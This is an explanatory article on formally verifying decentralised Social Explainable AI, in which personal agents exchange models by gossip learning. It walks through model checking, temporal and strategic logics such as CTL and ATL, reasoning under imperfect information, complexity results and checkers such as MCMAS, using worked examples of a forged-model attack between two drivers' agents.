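# Can the Trustworthiness of Distributed Social AI Be Formally Verified?

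## Social AI, its promises and the basics of formal verification

Social Explainable AI (SAI) is a design for artificial intelligence in which each person has their own AI agent, and these agents learn and make decisions by interacting directly with one another instead of through a company's central servers. The name comes from a European research project led by Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The project ran from March 2021 to October 2024, according to the records of Central European University, one of the partners. Its designers promised a trustworthy alternative to the usual arrangement, in which a firm gathers personal data in one place and processes them with models that even specialists struggle to interpret.

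Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to establish mathematically whether a system, as described, meets a precisely stated requirement. Whether it can establish that distributed social AI is trustworthy depends on what "trustworthy" covers, and on how much of a network of software agents and the people behind them can be described mathematically.

### What the project set out to build

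UKRI's *SAI* (UKRI is the British public research funder) gives the project's own description of its five aims. *Individuation* gives each person a Personal AI Valet (PAIV), an agent that acts as that person's proxy among many other PAIVs. *Personalisation* means that the PAIV processes its user's data with an explainable model fitted to that user. *Purposeful interaction* means that the PAIVs use these local models to build a shared global model or reach collective decisions. *Human-centricity* requires that quantifiable models of individual and group human behaviour drive the algorithms and the exchanges between PAIVs. *Explainability by design* extends explanation techniques with those behavioural models and with network science, so that people can understand the global model as well as their own.

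One planned application was private traffic management. Suppose Ana and Ben drive in the same city, and each has a PAIV that learns from its owner's journeys to predict congestion. Ana drives mostly in the north and Ben mostly in the south. Both would get better predictions if they pooled their experience, but neither wants to share a log of every trip.

Current attempts to build SAI deal with this by gossip learning, according to Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*. The method goes back to Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, and in its usual form it repeats three steps:

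1. Ana's PAIV sends its newest machine-learning model to another PAIV, which it picks at random. Say it picks Ben's.
2. Ben's PAIV merges the incoming model with one it already holds, for instance by averaging the two.
3. Ben's PAIV updates the merged model on Ben's own journeys, and the result is ready to send on.

Models pass from participant to participant without a server and improve a little at each stop, while the raw data stay where they are. Ormándi and colleagues designed the method for networks in which messages arrive late or get lost and participants come and go, and proved that the models still converge. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) applies it to images of tissue. There, a coefficient β sets the weight given to the neighbours' models, from 0, where a participant keeps its own model, to 1, where it replaces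 that model with the average of its neighbours' models. The higher β is, the more Ben's predictions depend on agents he knows nothing about.

Keeping raw data local is also a weaker privacy guarantee than it sounds. Ormándi and colleagues named privacy as a main goal but did not analyse it. Later work has looked at what can be learned from the models that devices pass to each other. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) deals with attacks that try to tell from a model whether a given person's data was used to train it.

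The project's description is ambitious and rather general about trust. It presents the design as a response to expectations of "trustworthy, privacy-respectful AI" and cites the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which call for human agency, transparency and explainability. The PAIV would let people store and analyse their digital traces "privately and safely". The agents' collective decisions would be transparent, explainable and tailored to each user's needs and constraints. The partners planned to validate these principles on use cases with real and synthetic data, but UKRI's text gives no criterion for deciding whether a system is trustworthy.

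It also does not discuss agents that cheat. A smaller project by CNR and Central European University, described in AI4Europe's *social AI gossiping*, did raise the problem. Where some devices may be untrustworthy, the rest must "decide who can be trusted and why". In 2023, Kurpiewski and colleagues at the Polish Academy of Sciences, a partner in SAI, judged that research on the design "largely ignores" what malicious or faulty agents might do.

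### Trust, trustworthiness and what users would want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Ana may trust a PAIV that a hacker controls, or distrust one that works perfectly. A proof about the software could at best establish its trustworthiness.

Researchers who study how users treat AI advice also distinguish trust from reliance, which is what the user actually does. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have to rely on a system they have little trust in. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. On this view, more trust is not necessarily better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a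 study of people who seek health information from language models, takes the same position.

Specialists do not agree on what trustworthiness includes, either. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, found technical, psychological, ethical and societal ideas of trustworthiness that sometimes conflict. The properties below are therefore a working list, drawn from the project's promises, the European guidelines behind them, and research on attacks and on reliance.

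| Property | What it would mean for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| Resistance to compromised agents | Malicious code in Ben's PAIV cannot ruin the predictions of Ana's. |
| Eventual benefit to users | After enough exchanges, both PAIVs predict traffic better than they did at the start. |
| Privacy | Ben cannot work out from the models he receives where Ana lives. |
| Explainability | Ana can find out why her PAIV sent her round the ring road. |
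| Accountability | When a bad forecast makes Ana miss a flight, someone can trace which agent supplied it and who answers for that agent. |
| Continued human control | Ana can overrule a route or stop the exchange of models, and her PAIV complies. |
| Reliance that matches actual reliability | Ana follows the advice on roads her PAIV predicts well and checks a map for the others. |

Some of these are much easier to express mathematically than others. Resistance and eventual benefit concern what the agents do over time, which is where verification tools are strongest. Privacy is harder because we can't tell from a single run of the system whether Ben could infer Ana's address. We have to compare runs in which she lives in different places and check whether Ben would see any difference.

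Explainability and reliance depend partly on Ana's thinking, and the evidence on both is discouraging even before anyone tries to write a formula for them. The project's Sheffield team reported that methods that extract a rationale after a model has made its prediction were not robust on text from unfamiliar domains or when the data drifted over time. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Interventions improved it in seven, reduced it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

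### A formal model of two agents

Verifying anything about Ana's and Ben's PAIVs first requires a *formal model*, which is a mathematical description of the situations the system can be in and the steps between them. A formal model is different from the machine-learning models that the PAIVs exchange.

A *state* is a snapshot of everything the description tracks. Suppose it tracks only whether each of two PAIVs makes poor or good traffic predictions, which gives four states. A *transition* is one step from a state to the next. A PAIV with poor predictions may train on its owner's journeys until its predictions are good. A PAIV with good predictions may send its model to the other, which keeps the better of the two models. Both may also wait, which leaves the state unchanged. The system starts in state s0.

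| State | Ana's predictions | Ben's predictions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | poor | poor | s0, s1, s2 |
| s1 | good | poor | s1, s3 |
| s2 | poor | good | s2, s3 |
| s3 | good | good | s3 |

A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state has a transition to the next. In the path s0, s1, s3, s3, …, Ana's PAIV trains and sends its model to Ben's, after which nothing changes.

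The requirement, or *specification*, also has to take mathematical form, and for this verifiers use temporal logic. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", at this state and every later one on the path. F means "eventually", at this state or some later one. Since several paths can lead out of the same state, the logic CTL puts another letter in front, A for "on all paths" or E for "on at least one path". With *a* for "Ana's predictions are good" and *b* for "Ben's predictions are good", one can write:

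- AG(*a* → AG *a*): whatever happens, once Ana's predictions are good they stay good.
- AF(*a* ∧ *b*): on every path, there comes a point at which both are good.
- EF(*a* ∧ *b*): on at least one path, there comes such a point.

Model checking is an automatic search that decides whether a formal model satisfies a formula of this sort. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in the early 1980s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, they attribute much of its practical success to counterexamples. When a model fails a requirement, the tool produces a path on which the failure occurs, and engineers can use that path to find the fault.

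The search for an "always" formula can be very simple. Merz's *An introduction to model checking* describes a procedure that keeps one list of visited states and another of states to explore. It checks each state in turn, adds its successors, and stops when there are no new states to explore. In the two-agent model it would visit four states. Ana's predictions are good in s1 and s3, and no transition leads from either to a state where they are poor, so AG(*a* → AG *a*) holds.

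To check the "eventually" formula AF(*a* ∧ *b*), the checker works backward. It starts with s3, the only state where both predictions are good. It then adds any state whose next states *all* lie in the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. States s1 and s2 can each lead to s3, but each can also lead back to itself, so neither is added. State s0 is never added either, so the formula is false. The counterexample is the path s0, s0, s0, ..., on which both PAIVs wait forever.

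Suppose the designers now forbid waiting before both predictions are good. States s1 and s2 can then lead only to s3, so both join the set. State s0 can lead only to s1 or s2, so it joins too, and AF(*a* ∧ *b*) becomes true. The calculation shows that the promised benefit depends on nobody waiting indefinitely, a condition the designers might never have written down.

Testers, by contrast, run the actual software on chosen inputs and watch the results. If both PAIVs trained promptly in a hundred runs, every run would end well and none would reveal the path on which they wait for ever. As Katoen (2013) teaches in *Introduction to Model Checking*, testing can show that errors are present but not that they are absent. His best example of what an exhaustive search can add is the Needham–Schroeder protocol for secure communication, which contained an error that went unnoticed for 17 years. Testing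 still has one clear advantage, which is that it exercises the real system, whereas a model checker works on a description of it.

That description also grows quickly. If each of *n* agents can be in *m* local states, the whole system can have up to *m*ⁿ global states, a problem known as state-space explosion. Four states are enough for Ana and Ben only because the table leaves out nearly everything. In *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction*, Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski needed 5,832 states to model two PAIVs that gather data, learn and share.

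### Three conditions behind any guarantee

A verdict of "true" from a model checker becomes a guarantee about Ana's real PAIV only under three conditions, and each can fail separately.

The formal model must cover everything the real system can do. The table above assumes that both PAIVs are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. Suppose instead that malicious code in Ben's PAIV passes off a poor model as an excellent one, an attack that Kurpiewski and colleagues consider. Ana's PAIV accepts the forgery and discards its own better model. The system now has a transition from s1 back to s0 that the table lacks, and the path s0, s1, s0 breaks the rule that Ana's good predictions stay good. The checker correctly approved that rule for the system in the table, which left out the attack. In his part of the Turing lecture in 2009, Sifakis called for a checkable relation between a system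 and its formal model, so that whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. He thought this fairly straightforward for digital circuits, harder for software, and beyond current knowledge for software and hardware together at full detail. The systems he had in mind did not include learned models or human users such as Ana.

The formula must also express what people want. Katoen separates verification, which checks that engineers are building the thing right, from validation, which checks that they are building the right thing. The meaning of AF(*a* ∧ *b*) depends on how "good" is defined. If it stands for average accuracy across the city, the formula can be true even when the forecasts for Ana's street are useless. Software can check automatically whether a set of requirements is free of contradiction, but Sifakis saw no agreement even on what it would mean for the set to be complete.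 He named privacy among the requirements that still lacked rigorous formalisms.

The checker must also be sound, meaning that if it reports that a formula holds, the formula must hold in the formal model. This is the most technical condition and probably the easiest to meet. To save memory, some tools store a short signature of each visited state instead of the state itself. If two states share a signature, the search may skip one of them and miss a violation, as Merz explains. A formula can also have a different meaning in the tool than in the textbook. Jamroga and colleagues found that UPPAAL, the widely used checker they chose, includes runs that stop even though they could continue. AF(*a* ∧ *b*) would then be false for Ana and Ben even with waiting forbidden, because a run could stop at s0. The researchers had to adjust their formal models to restore the standard meaning. This kind of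 error raises a false alarm, which is at least safer than wrongly reporting that a formula holds.

Ana's and Ben's PAIVs serve different people, though they have so far been described as two parts of one machine. CTL can express that a good outcome is inevitable or possible, but Ana needs to know whether her PAIV can secure good predictions even when Ben's has other goals and works against it. This requires a logic that can express what an agent or group can force whatever the others do, such as alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

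Researchers who favour such logics want to prove properties of the interaction before anyone relies on it. Others would let agents act without a prior proof of their behaviour and have a separate program check each action against verified rules at runtime. Sceptics doubt that even a flawless proof or rule-checker gives Ana good reason to trust what her PAIV does on the road.

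## The case for proving what agents can force

Whether Ana's PAIV can secure good predictions against Ben's is a question of *strategic ability*, the power of an agent or group to bring about an outcome whatever the others do. Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues (2019) argue in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* that much of what people want from interacting agents takes this form. Most functionality requirements mean that authorised users can reach their legitimate goals, and many security requirements mean that unauthorised users cannot reach their goals. Kurpiewski and colleagues applied the idea to SAI and described security as the inability of the "bad guys" to disrupt the system.

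Formulas of strategic ability put the name of the agent or coalition in double angle brackets. *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models* (2025) uses a self-driving taxi as an example. The formula ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G ¬*fatality* means that the taxi can drive so that nobody is ever killed. The formula ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩F *destination* means that the taxi and its passenger can together ensure they arrive, no matter what anyone else does. For SAI, Kurpiewski and colleagues suggest asking whether one malicious agent can stop all the others from ever building a good global model, even if they unite against it. One can also ask how many uncompromised agents are needed to prevent a given attack.

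This approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to guess how an attacker will behave. A proof that Ana's PAIV can force an outcome covers every sequence of actions that Ben's PAIV can take in the formal model, including sequences nobody has thought of. The proof can also yield a strategy that designers could program into Ana's PAIV.

### What it means to force an outcome

The table of states in the previous section showed where the system could go next, but not whose choices took it there. A *concurrent game structure* supplies the missing information. It consists of:

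- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states, with a list of the facts that hold in each;
- for every agent and every state, at least one action that the agent can take there;
- a transition function, which gives the next state once every agent has chosen an action.

"Concurrent" means that the agents choose at the same time, so none of them can wait to see what the others do.

A *strategy* is a complete plan that tells an agent what to do in every situation. The simplest kind, a memoryless strategy, assigns one action to each state. A strategy for a coalition *A* is a collection of such plans, one per member. Once the coalition has settled on a strategy *s*, the system can still develop in many ways, because the other agents remain free to do as they like. The *outcome* of *s* from a state *q* is the set of all paths that start at *q* and on which the members of *A* stick to their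 plans. The central definition is then:

> ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true at *q* if *A* has a strategy such that γ holds on every path in its outcome from *q*.

The coalition must have a single plan that works whatever the others do, not just a good reply to each thing they might do.

This gives a different answer from CTL in the simple model of Ana and Ben. If *a* means "Ana's predictions are good", then AF *a* is false, because both PAIVs might wait forever. But waiting is partly Ana's choice. If nothing Ben's PAIV does can block or delay her PAIV's training, then ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩F *a* is true, because her PAIV can train.

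Three logics use this idea, but they differ in how much a formula can express. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) sets out ATL, which requires a single temporal operator (G, F, X for "in the next state", or U for "until") directly after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. ATL* removes this restriction. It can express ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩(GF *send* → F *a*), meaning that Ana's PAIV can eventually obtain good predictions provided that Ben's never permanently stops sending models. Strategy Logic gofurther and lets a formula refer to particular strategies and compare them. It can express that no PAIV would do better by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

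### How a checker finds the answer

If agents always know the current state, a checker can decide ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G *p* without trying out strategies one by one. It works as follows:

1. Collect all the states in which *p* holds.
2. Remove every state from which *A* has no joint action that keeps the system inside the collection whatever the others do.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Let Pre(*Y*) be the set of states from which *A* has a joint action that leads into *Y* whatever the others choose. The checker starts with *Y*₀, the states where *p* holds, and computes *Y*ᵢ₊₁ = *Y*ᵢ ∩ Pre(*Y*ᵢ). The set can only shrink, so the process must stop. The final set is a *greatest fixpoint*, the largest set of *p*-states that *A* can stay inside forever. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a loop of this kind as one part of a checker for the richer logic ATL\*.

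Suppose that Ana's PAIV starts offline with good predictions and can connect to Ben's.

| State | Ana's predictions | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| offline | good | Ana's PAIV stays offline, or connects |
| connected | good | Ben's PAIV waits, or starts a transfer |
| transfer | good | Ben's PAIV delivers a genuine model (back to *connected*) or a forged one (on to *spoiled*) |
| spoiled | poor | Nothing changes |

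To check whether Ana's PAIV can keep its predictions good forever, the checker starts with the states *offline*, *connected* and *transfer*. It removes *transfer*, because Ben's PAIV can deliver a forged model there. It must then remove *connected* too, because Ben's PAIV can start a transfer from there. It keeps *offline*, because Ana's PAIV can choose to stay there, and the next pass changes nothing.

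The formula is therefore true in *offline*, and the strategy that makes it true is to never connect. This guarantee is correct but useless, since the point of SAI is to exchange models. A security requirement must be paired with a functionality requirement, and ideally one strategy satisfies both.

For "eventually" formulas, the checker searches backward from the goal, as in CTL, except that it adds every state from which *A* can force the system into the set of states collected so far.

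### Why stopping the attacker is not the same as protecting the user

Defining security as an attacker's inability to do harm has a weakness, which a very small game can illustrate. Suppose that in each round Ana's PAIV receives one model from Ben and one from another driver, Carla, and an attacker corrupts one of them on the way. The PAIV has time to inspect only one model before merging the two, and it discards that model if it finds corruption. The attacker and the PAIV choose their models simultaneously.

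| | Attacker corrupts Ben's model | Attacker corrupts Carla's model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's PAIV inspects Ben's | safe | harm |
| Ana's PAIV inspects Carla's | harm | safe |

The attacker can't force harm, because Ana's PAIV might inspect whichever model is corrupt, so ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩X *harm* is false. But Ana's PAIV can't force safety either, because the attacker might corrupt the model the PAIV doesn't inspect, so ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩X ¬*harm* is false too.

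The implication holds in only one direction. If Ana's PAIV could force safety, the attacker could not force harm, because playing the two strategies against each other would have to produce both safety and harm. But if the attacker cannot force harm, it follows only that the attacker cannot rule out a safe result, not that the PAIV can force one. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (Hausmann, Humml and colleagues, 2025) uses separate operators for what a coalition can enforce and what it cannot prevent.

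Playing more rounds doesn't change either verdict. Whatever plan the attacker follows, Ana's PAIV could still pick the right model every time, but this soon becomes very unlikely. If the attacker chooses by flipping a fair coin each round, it succeeds with probability 1/2 regardless of how Ana's PAIV chooses. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 1023/1024, or about 99.9%. A checker would correctly report that the attacker cannot force harm, even though harm is almost certain.

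Designers who want real protection should therefore check what the defender can force. That requirement may be too strict for some purposes. If an attack worked once in a million rounds, ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩G ¬*harm* would still be false, although Ana might accept that risk. Ordinary ATL can't distinguish this case from the one with even odds. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli mention that researchers have extended ATL to systems with random transitions, and such an extension is probably the better choice when the odds matter.

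### When an agent cannot tell situations apart

So far we have assumed that Ana's PAIV always knows which state the system is in. Jamroga and colleagues call this assumption "rather unrealistic", and for SAI it clearly is. Kurpiewski and colleagues use the term *impersonator* for an agent that passes off a poor model as an excellent one. Such an agent succeeds only because the receiver can't tell the difference.

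Suppose a model arrives with a claimed quality of "high". In state *g* the model is genuine, and Ana's PAIV should accept it. In state *f* it is forged, and the PAIV should reject it. With full information, the PAIV could follow this strategy. But the model displays the same claimed quality in both states, so the PAIV can't tell *g* from *f*.

To represent *imperfect information*, a concurrent game structure also records which states look the same to each agent. A strategy must then be *uniform*, meaning the agent takes the same action in states it can't tell apart. Ana's PAIV has only two uniform strategies: always accepting, which is a mistake in *f*, and always rejecting, which is a mistake in *g*. It therefore can't guarantee a correct decision under imperfect information. Jamroga and colleagues say that the full-information version of a formula describes what agents might achieve if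 they could make "lucky guesses".

Ability can also be defined in a weaker or a stronger sense. If the model is genuine, the uniform strategy "always accept" succeeds, so in one sense Ana's PAIV is able to decide correctly, even though it can't know that this is the strategy to use. Researchers call this weaker notion *objective* ability. *Subjective* ability requires a strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Jamroga and colleagues prefer it because it captures "knowing how to play". It also seems to suit Ana better, since a PAIV that has a winning strategy but can't identify it is of little use to her.

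An agent's memory can also affect what it can force. Suppose Ana's PAIV can test an incoming model on her own journeys. The result, "pass" or "fail", appears for one step, during which the PAIV cannot act. Then the original display returns, showing only "high", and the PAIV must accept, reject or test again. A memoryless strategy still fails because it depends only on the current display. A strategy with *perfect recall* can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so it succeeds by testing once and acting on the result.

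Designers can get the same effect by storing the test result in the PAIV's own state. A memoryless strategy is then enough, but the formal model gets bigger.

### What the checks cost

How hard verification is depends heavily on the logic used and on the agents' information and memory. The table gives worst-case results for formal models that list every state and transition.

| Problem | Complexity | Meaning |
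|---|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | P-complete | Solvable in polynomial time |
| ATL*, perfect information | 2EXPTIME-complete | Time can grow as an exponential of an exponential |
| Strategy Logic, perfect information | Non-elementary | No fixed stack of exponentials is a limit on the time |
| ATL, imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | At least as hard as any problem in NP |
| ATL, imperfect information, perfect recall | Undecidable | No algorithm can solve every case |

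Alur and colleagues showed that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game structure multiplied by the length of the formula. This is fast relative to the structure, but the structure may be far too large to build. It can be exponentially larger than the agent-by-agent description that designers write, a problem known as state-space explosion. The number of combined actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With twenty agents that have two actions each, every global state has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to consider.

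Much of the extra computation for ATL* comes from the formula. The checker of Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli translates the formula's temporal part into an automaton, a machine that tracks whether a path satisfies it, and combines this with the formal model. As an example of double exponential growth, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Short formulas can still be manageable. Full Strategy Logic has even higher complexity, although a fragment that limits each formula to one goal has the same complexity as ATL*.

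Imperfect information makes even plain ATL hard to check. For memoryless strategies, the problem falls in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given instant answers to problems in NP. Checking a given uniform strategy is easy, since the checker deletes the transitions the strategy rules out and examines what remains, but finding one is hard. An agent with two actions in each of 30 distinguishable situations has 2³⁰ memoryless strategies, more than a billion. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case, and it adds to state-space explosion.

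The undecidability result in the last row of the table is the most surprising. Researchers had cited it for years on the basis of a private communication, until *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave a formal proof. The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition that can avoid an error state forever if and only if the Turing machine never halts. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts, none can decide in general whether the coalition can win.

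In the construction, different branches of the game stand for different cells of the machine's tape. Agent 3 chooses the branch, and the two partners, agents 1 and 2, don't fully know which one they are on. Agent 1 confuses certain neighbouring branches and agent 2 confuses others. Each must act the same way on branches that look the same to it, so an action that is necessary on one branch carries over to the next. This passes information along the tape, and the partners can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine correctly at every step.

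Some questions about agents with memory are still decidable. Jamroga and colleagues list several, including those about the abilities of a single agent or of a coalition whose members all have the same knowledge. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) extended decidability to further cases, such as agents whose observations form a hierarchy. Questions about what Ana's PAIV can do on its own are therefore decidable. Questions about a coalition of PAIVs may not be, since each holds private data that the others can't see, so they have neither the same knowledge nor an obvious hierarchy.

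Real PAIVs also have finite memory. If designers fix how much an agent can remember and include that memory in its state, the question becomes decidable again, though the formal model may be enormous. All these results describe the worst case, and particular classes of systems may be easier to verify, as Jamroga and Knapik point out in *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*.

### Approximate answers

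Because exact verification under imperfect information requires so much computation, Jamroga and colleagues proposed replacing the original formula with two that are usually easier to check, a *lower bound* and an *upper bound*. If the lower bound is true, the original must be true, and if the upper bound is false, the original must be false. The method is inconclusive when the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true.

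The checker computes the upper bound by assuming that the agents can see everything and running the ordinary fixpoint algorithm. If they can't reach their goal even then, they can't reach it with less information.

The lower bound takes more care. The ordinary algorithm picks an action for each state separately, so it might tell Ana's PAIV to accept in one state and reject in another that looks exactly the same. For a single agent that wants to reach a goal, a safe version works with whole clusters of indistinguishable states:

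1. Collect the clusters in which the goal holds in every state, so that the agent knows it has succeeded.
2. Add a cluster if one action, taken throughout it, always leads into the collection.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The clusters don't overlap, so the resulting plan never contradicts itself. Jamroga and colleagues refined step 2 so that the agent may take several steps inside a cluster before leaving it. This helps when the agent doesn't notice that something has happened. Coalitions need larger clusters, because states that one member can distinguish may look the same to another. For a single agent, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the size of the formal model and the length of the formula.

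The method gives no verdict on the forged model example, even though an exact checker could decide it by trying just two strategies. The upper bound is true because Ana's PAIV can decide correctly with full information, but the lower bound is false because no single action works in both *g* and *f*. The upper bound leaves out the uncertainty that an impersonator exploits, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

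Results on larger examples were much better. In one experiment, a coercer tries to ensure that a voter either votes as instructed or gets punished. An exact checker took about 15 seconds with two voters and failed to finish within 48 hours with three. The bounds agreed in every case up to five voters, where the model had more than 660,000 states, although computing the lower bound for five took over an hour and a half. For a second formula, which was false, the exact checker was faster, taking 0.16 seconds with five voters compared with 102 seconds for the lower bound.

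Jamroga and colleagues also tried the method on the last few tricks of bridge games, where the player who has to win the tricks cannot see the opponents' hands. The bounds agreed on every deal, including random ones with around 600,000 states. Agreement fell to 80% in the largest version they could test with an absent-minded player, who does not notice the cards until the end of each trick. These games used small decks, and Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski had reported in an earlier paper, *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), that the gap between the bounds grew with decks of more than 20 cards. The method was also no use on two standard test problems in which agents forget their own recent actions. Jamroga and colleagues argue, fairly, that those problems are unrealistic, but the method's best results therefore come from examples its inventors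 chose.

Other researchers have also accepted incomplete answers. In *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone (2019) study agents with perfect recall. They replace the system with a perfect-information abstraction in which a formula can be true, false or undefined, and they refine the abstraction when the answer is undefined.

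*Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models* describes a more recent version of fixpoint approximation that tries to avoid the global state space by computing the lower bound on a much smaller model containing only one agent's local states. With five voters, this cut the verification time from 2,659 seconds to less than a hundredth of a second. Building the local model is now the slow part. It took over an hour with eight voters and gave no result within the two-hour limit with nine. In a voting scenario where people can change their votes, however, building a local model for 50 voters took under a minute.

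The method works only for individual agents with goals they can observe, so it doesn't yet apply to coalitions of PAIVs. Its speed also depended partly on the example, in which the voters are interchangeable and interact only with the coercer. This let the researchers simplify the construction. PAIVs interact directly with one another, so the same simplification may not work for them.

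## The model checkers available for multi-agent systems

A user checks a property of Ana's and Ben's PAIVs by giving a model checker a description of the agents and a formula that expresses the property. The available programs differ in which logic they support, what the agents are assumed to see, and how large a system they can handle. Most are research prototypes from university groups.

### MCMAS

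MCMAS, from Imperial College London, is one of the oldest and most widely used model checkers for multi-agent systems. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent separately. The user lists the agent's variables, its actions, a protocol that gives the actions it may take in each local state, and rules for how its variables change once all the agents have acted. Ana's PAIV might have a variable *quality*, with the values poor and good, and the actions *train*, *send* and *wait*. An agent called the environment represents everything else, such as a network that loses messages.

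*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a logic that adds knowledge to ATL. The formula K_Ben φ means that Ben's agent knows φ, i.e. that φ holds in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent. Privacy requires comparing different runs, and the knowledge operator makes this possible. For example, if *north* means that Ana lives in the north of the city, AG(¬K_Ben *north* ∧ ¬K_Ben ¬*north*) means that Ben's agent never finds out whether she does.

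This is a fairly weak form of privacy, because Ben's agent could be 99% sure of Ana's address without "knowing" it in this sense. Knowledge also depends only on the agent's current local state, so if Ben's PAIV keeps a log of old messages, the user must include the log in that state.

MCMAS searches *symbolically*, handling whole sets of states at once instead of listing each state. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. Suppose each of 20 PAIVs has either good or poor predictions. The set "at least one is good" contains 1,048,575 states, but its diagram needs only 20 questions, one per PAIV, because the first "yes" shows that a state belongs to the set. The order of the questions can greatly affect the size of a diagram, and MCMAS offers several ordering methods because none is best for every system.

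Lomuscio and colleagues report that they analysed models of business processes with up to 10¹² states without difficulty. They also tested a protocol that lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without revealing who. MCMAS verified the payer's privacy for 60 diners in 14 seconds, while the rival tool MCK took over 13 hours for 20 diners. But the number of agents is a poor predictor of running time. On a puzzle about racing horses, MCMAS took 2,450 seconds for 35 horses but only 224 seconds for 40, which its developers attribute to the larger model's more regular structure.

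MCMAS also lets an agent act differently in states it can't tell apart unless the user selects the option for uniform strategies, and this default could badly mislead someone who checks PAIVs with it. In the earlier example of the forged model, MCMAS would report by default that Ana's PAIV can always decide correctly. With the option on, it would report that the PAIV can't, but it would have to search through the possible uniform strategies to establish this.

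Imperial College London lists version 1.3.0 as the latest public release. The optional graphical interface still requires Java 7, which dates from 2011.

### Versions for Strategy Logic

Two extensions of MCMAS check formulas that refer to particular strategies. They read the same kind of ISPL file but make opposite assumptions about the agents.

MCMAS-SLK assumes memoryless agents with imperfect information. In *MCMAS-SLK*, Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues (2014) ran it on the diners' protocol with 17 participants and 9.4 million reachable states. The check took about 13 minutes, compared with 0.13 seconds for a version of the formula that didn't mention strategies. Most of the extra work comes from storing the strategies under which the formula holds at each state.

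They also tested the tool on a problem involving Nash equilibria, situations in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The tool had to find a procedure for dividing a cake such that every equilibrium gives the agents equal shares. It succeeded with two agents and a cake of two units, but with three units the decision diagrams grew to around a billion nodes and the check failed.

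MCMAS-SL[1G] assumes perfect recall and perfect information, and limits each formula to one goal. *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications* (Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, 2015) reports that it handled about 100,000 reachable states when the formula stayed fixed, but far fewer when the formula grew with the system. Finding a fair schedule for six processes sharing a resource took almost 24 hours, although the system had only 257 reachable states. Imperial College London's *Extensions for MCMAS* describes both extensions as experimental.

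### ATL\*AS and parity games

ATL\*AS, which Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli released in October 2025, checks the full logic ATL\*. It too reads a form of ISPL and searches symbolically. For systems that run forever, it turns the question into a *parity game*, a game for two players on a graph whose positions carry numbers called priorities. To check whether a coalition can guarantee a temporal property, it does the following:

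1. It translates the property into an automaton with a priority on each state. For GF *fresh*, meaning that fresh models reach Ana's PAIV infinitely often, two states are enough. One has priority 0 and is active whenever a fresh model has just arrived. The other has priority 1 and is active the rest of the time.
2. It combines the automaton with the formal model and splits each round into two moves. The coalition commits to a joint action, and then its opponents choose theirs.
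3. It computes the positions from which the coalition can win. The coalition wins an infinite play if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

The coalition wins if fresh models keep arriving, because priority 0 then keeps recurring, and loses if they stop, because only priority 1 recurs. Since the opponents move second, a winning action must work against every reply, as the definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ requires.

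Some systems always stop after a limited number of steps, so their runs are *finite traces*. For these, ATL\*AS can use a simpler kind of automaton and the fixpoint loop described earlier. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested this on two agents that share a counter and can each add one to it or wait. The symbolic version handled more than 3 million states in under 1.5 hours, while a version that listed every state took over 27 hours for about half a million.

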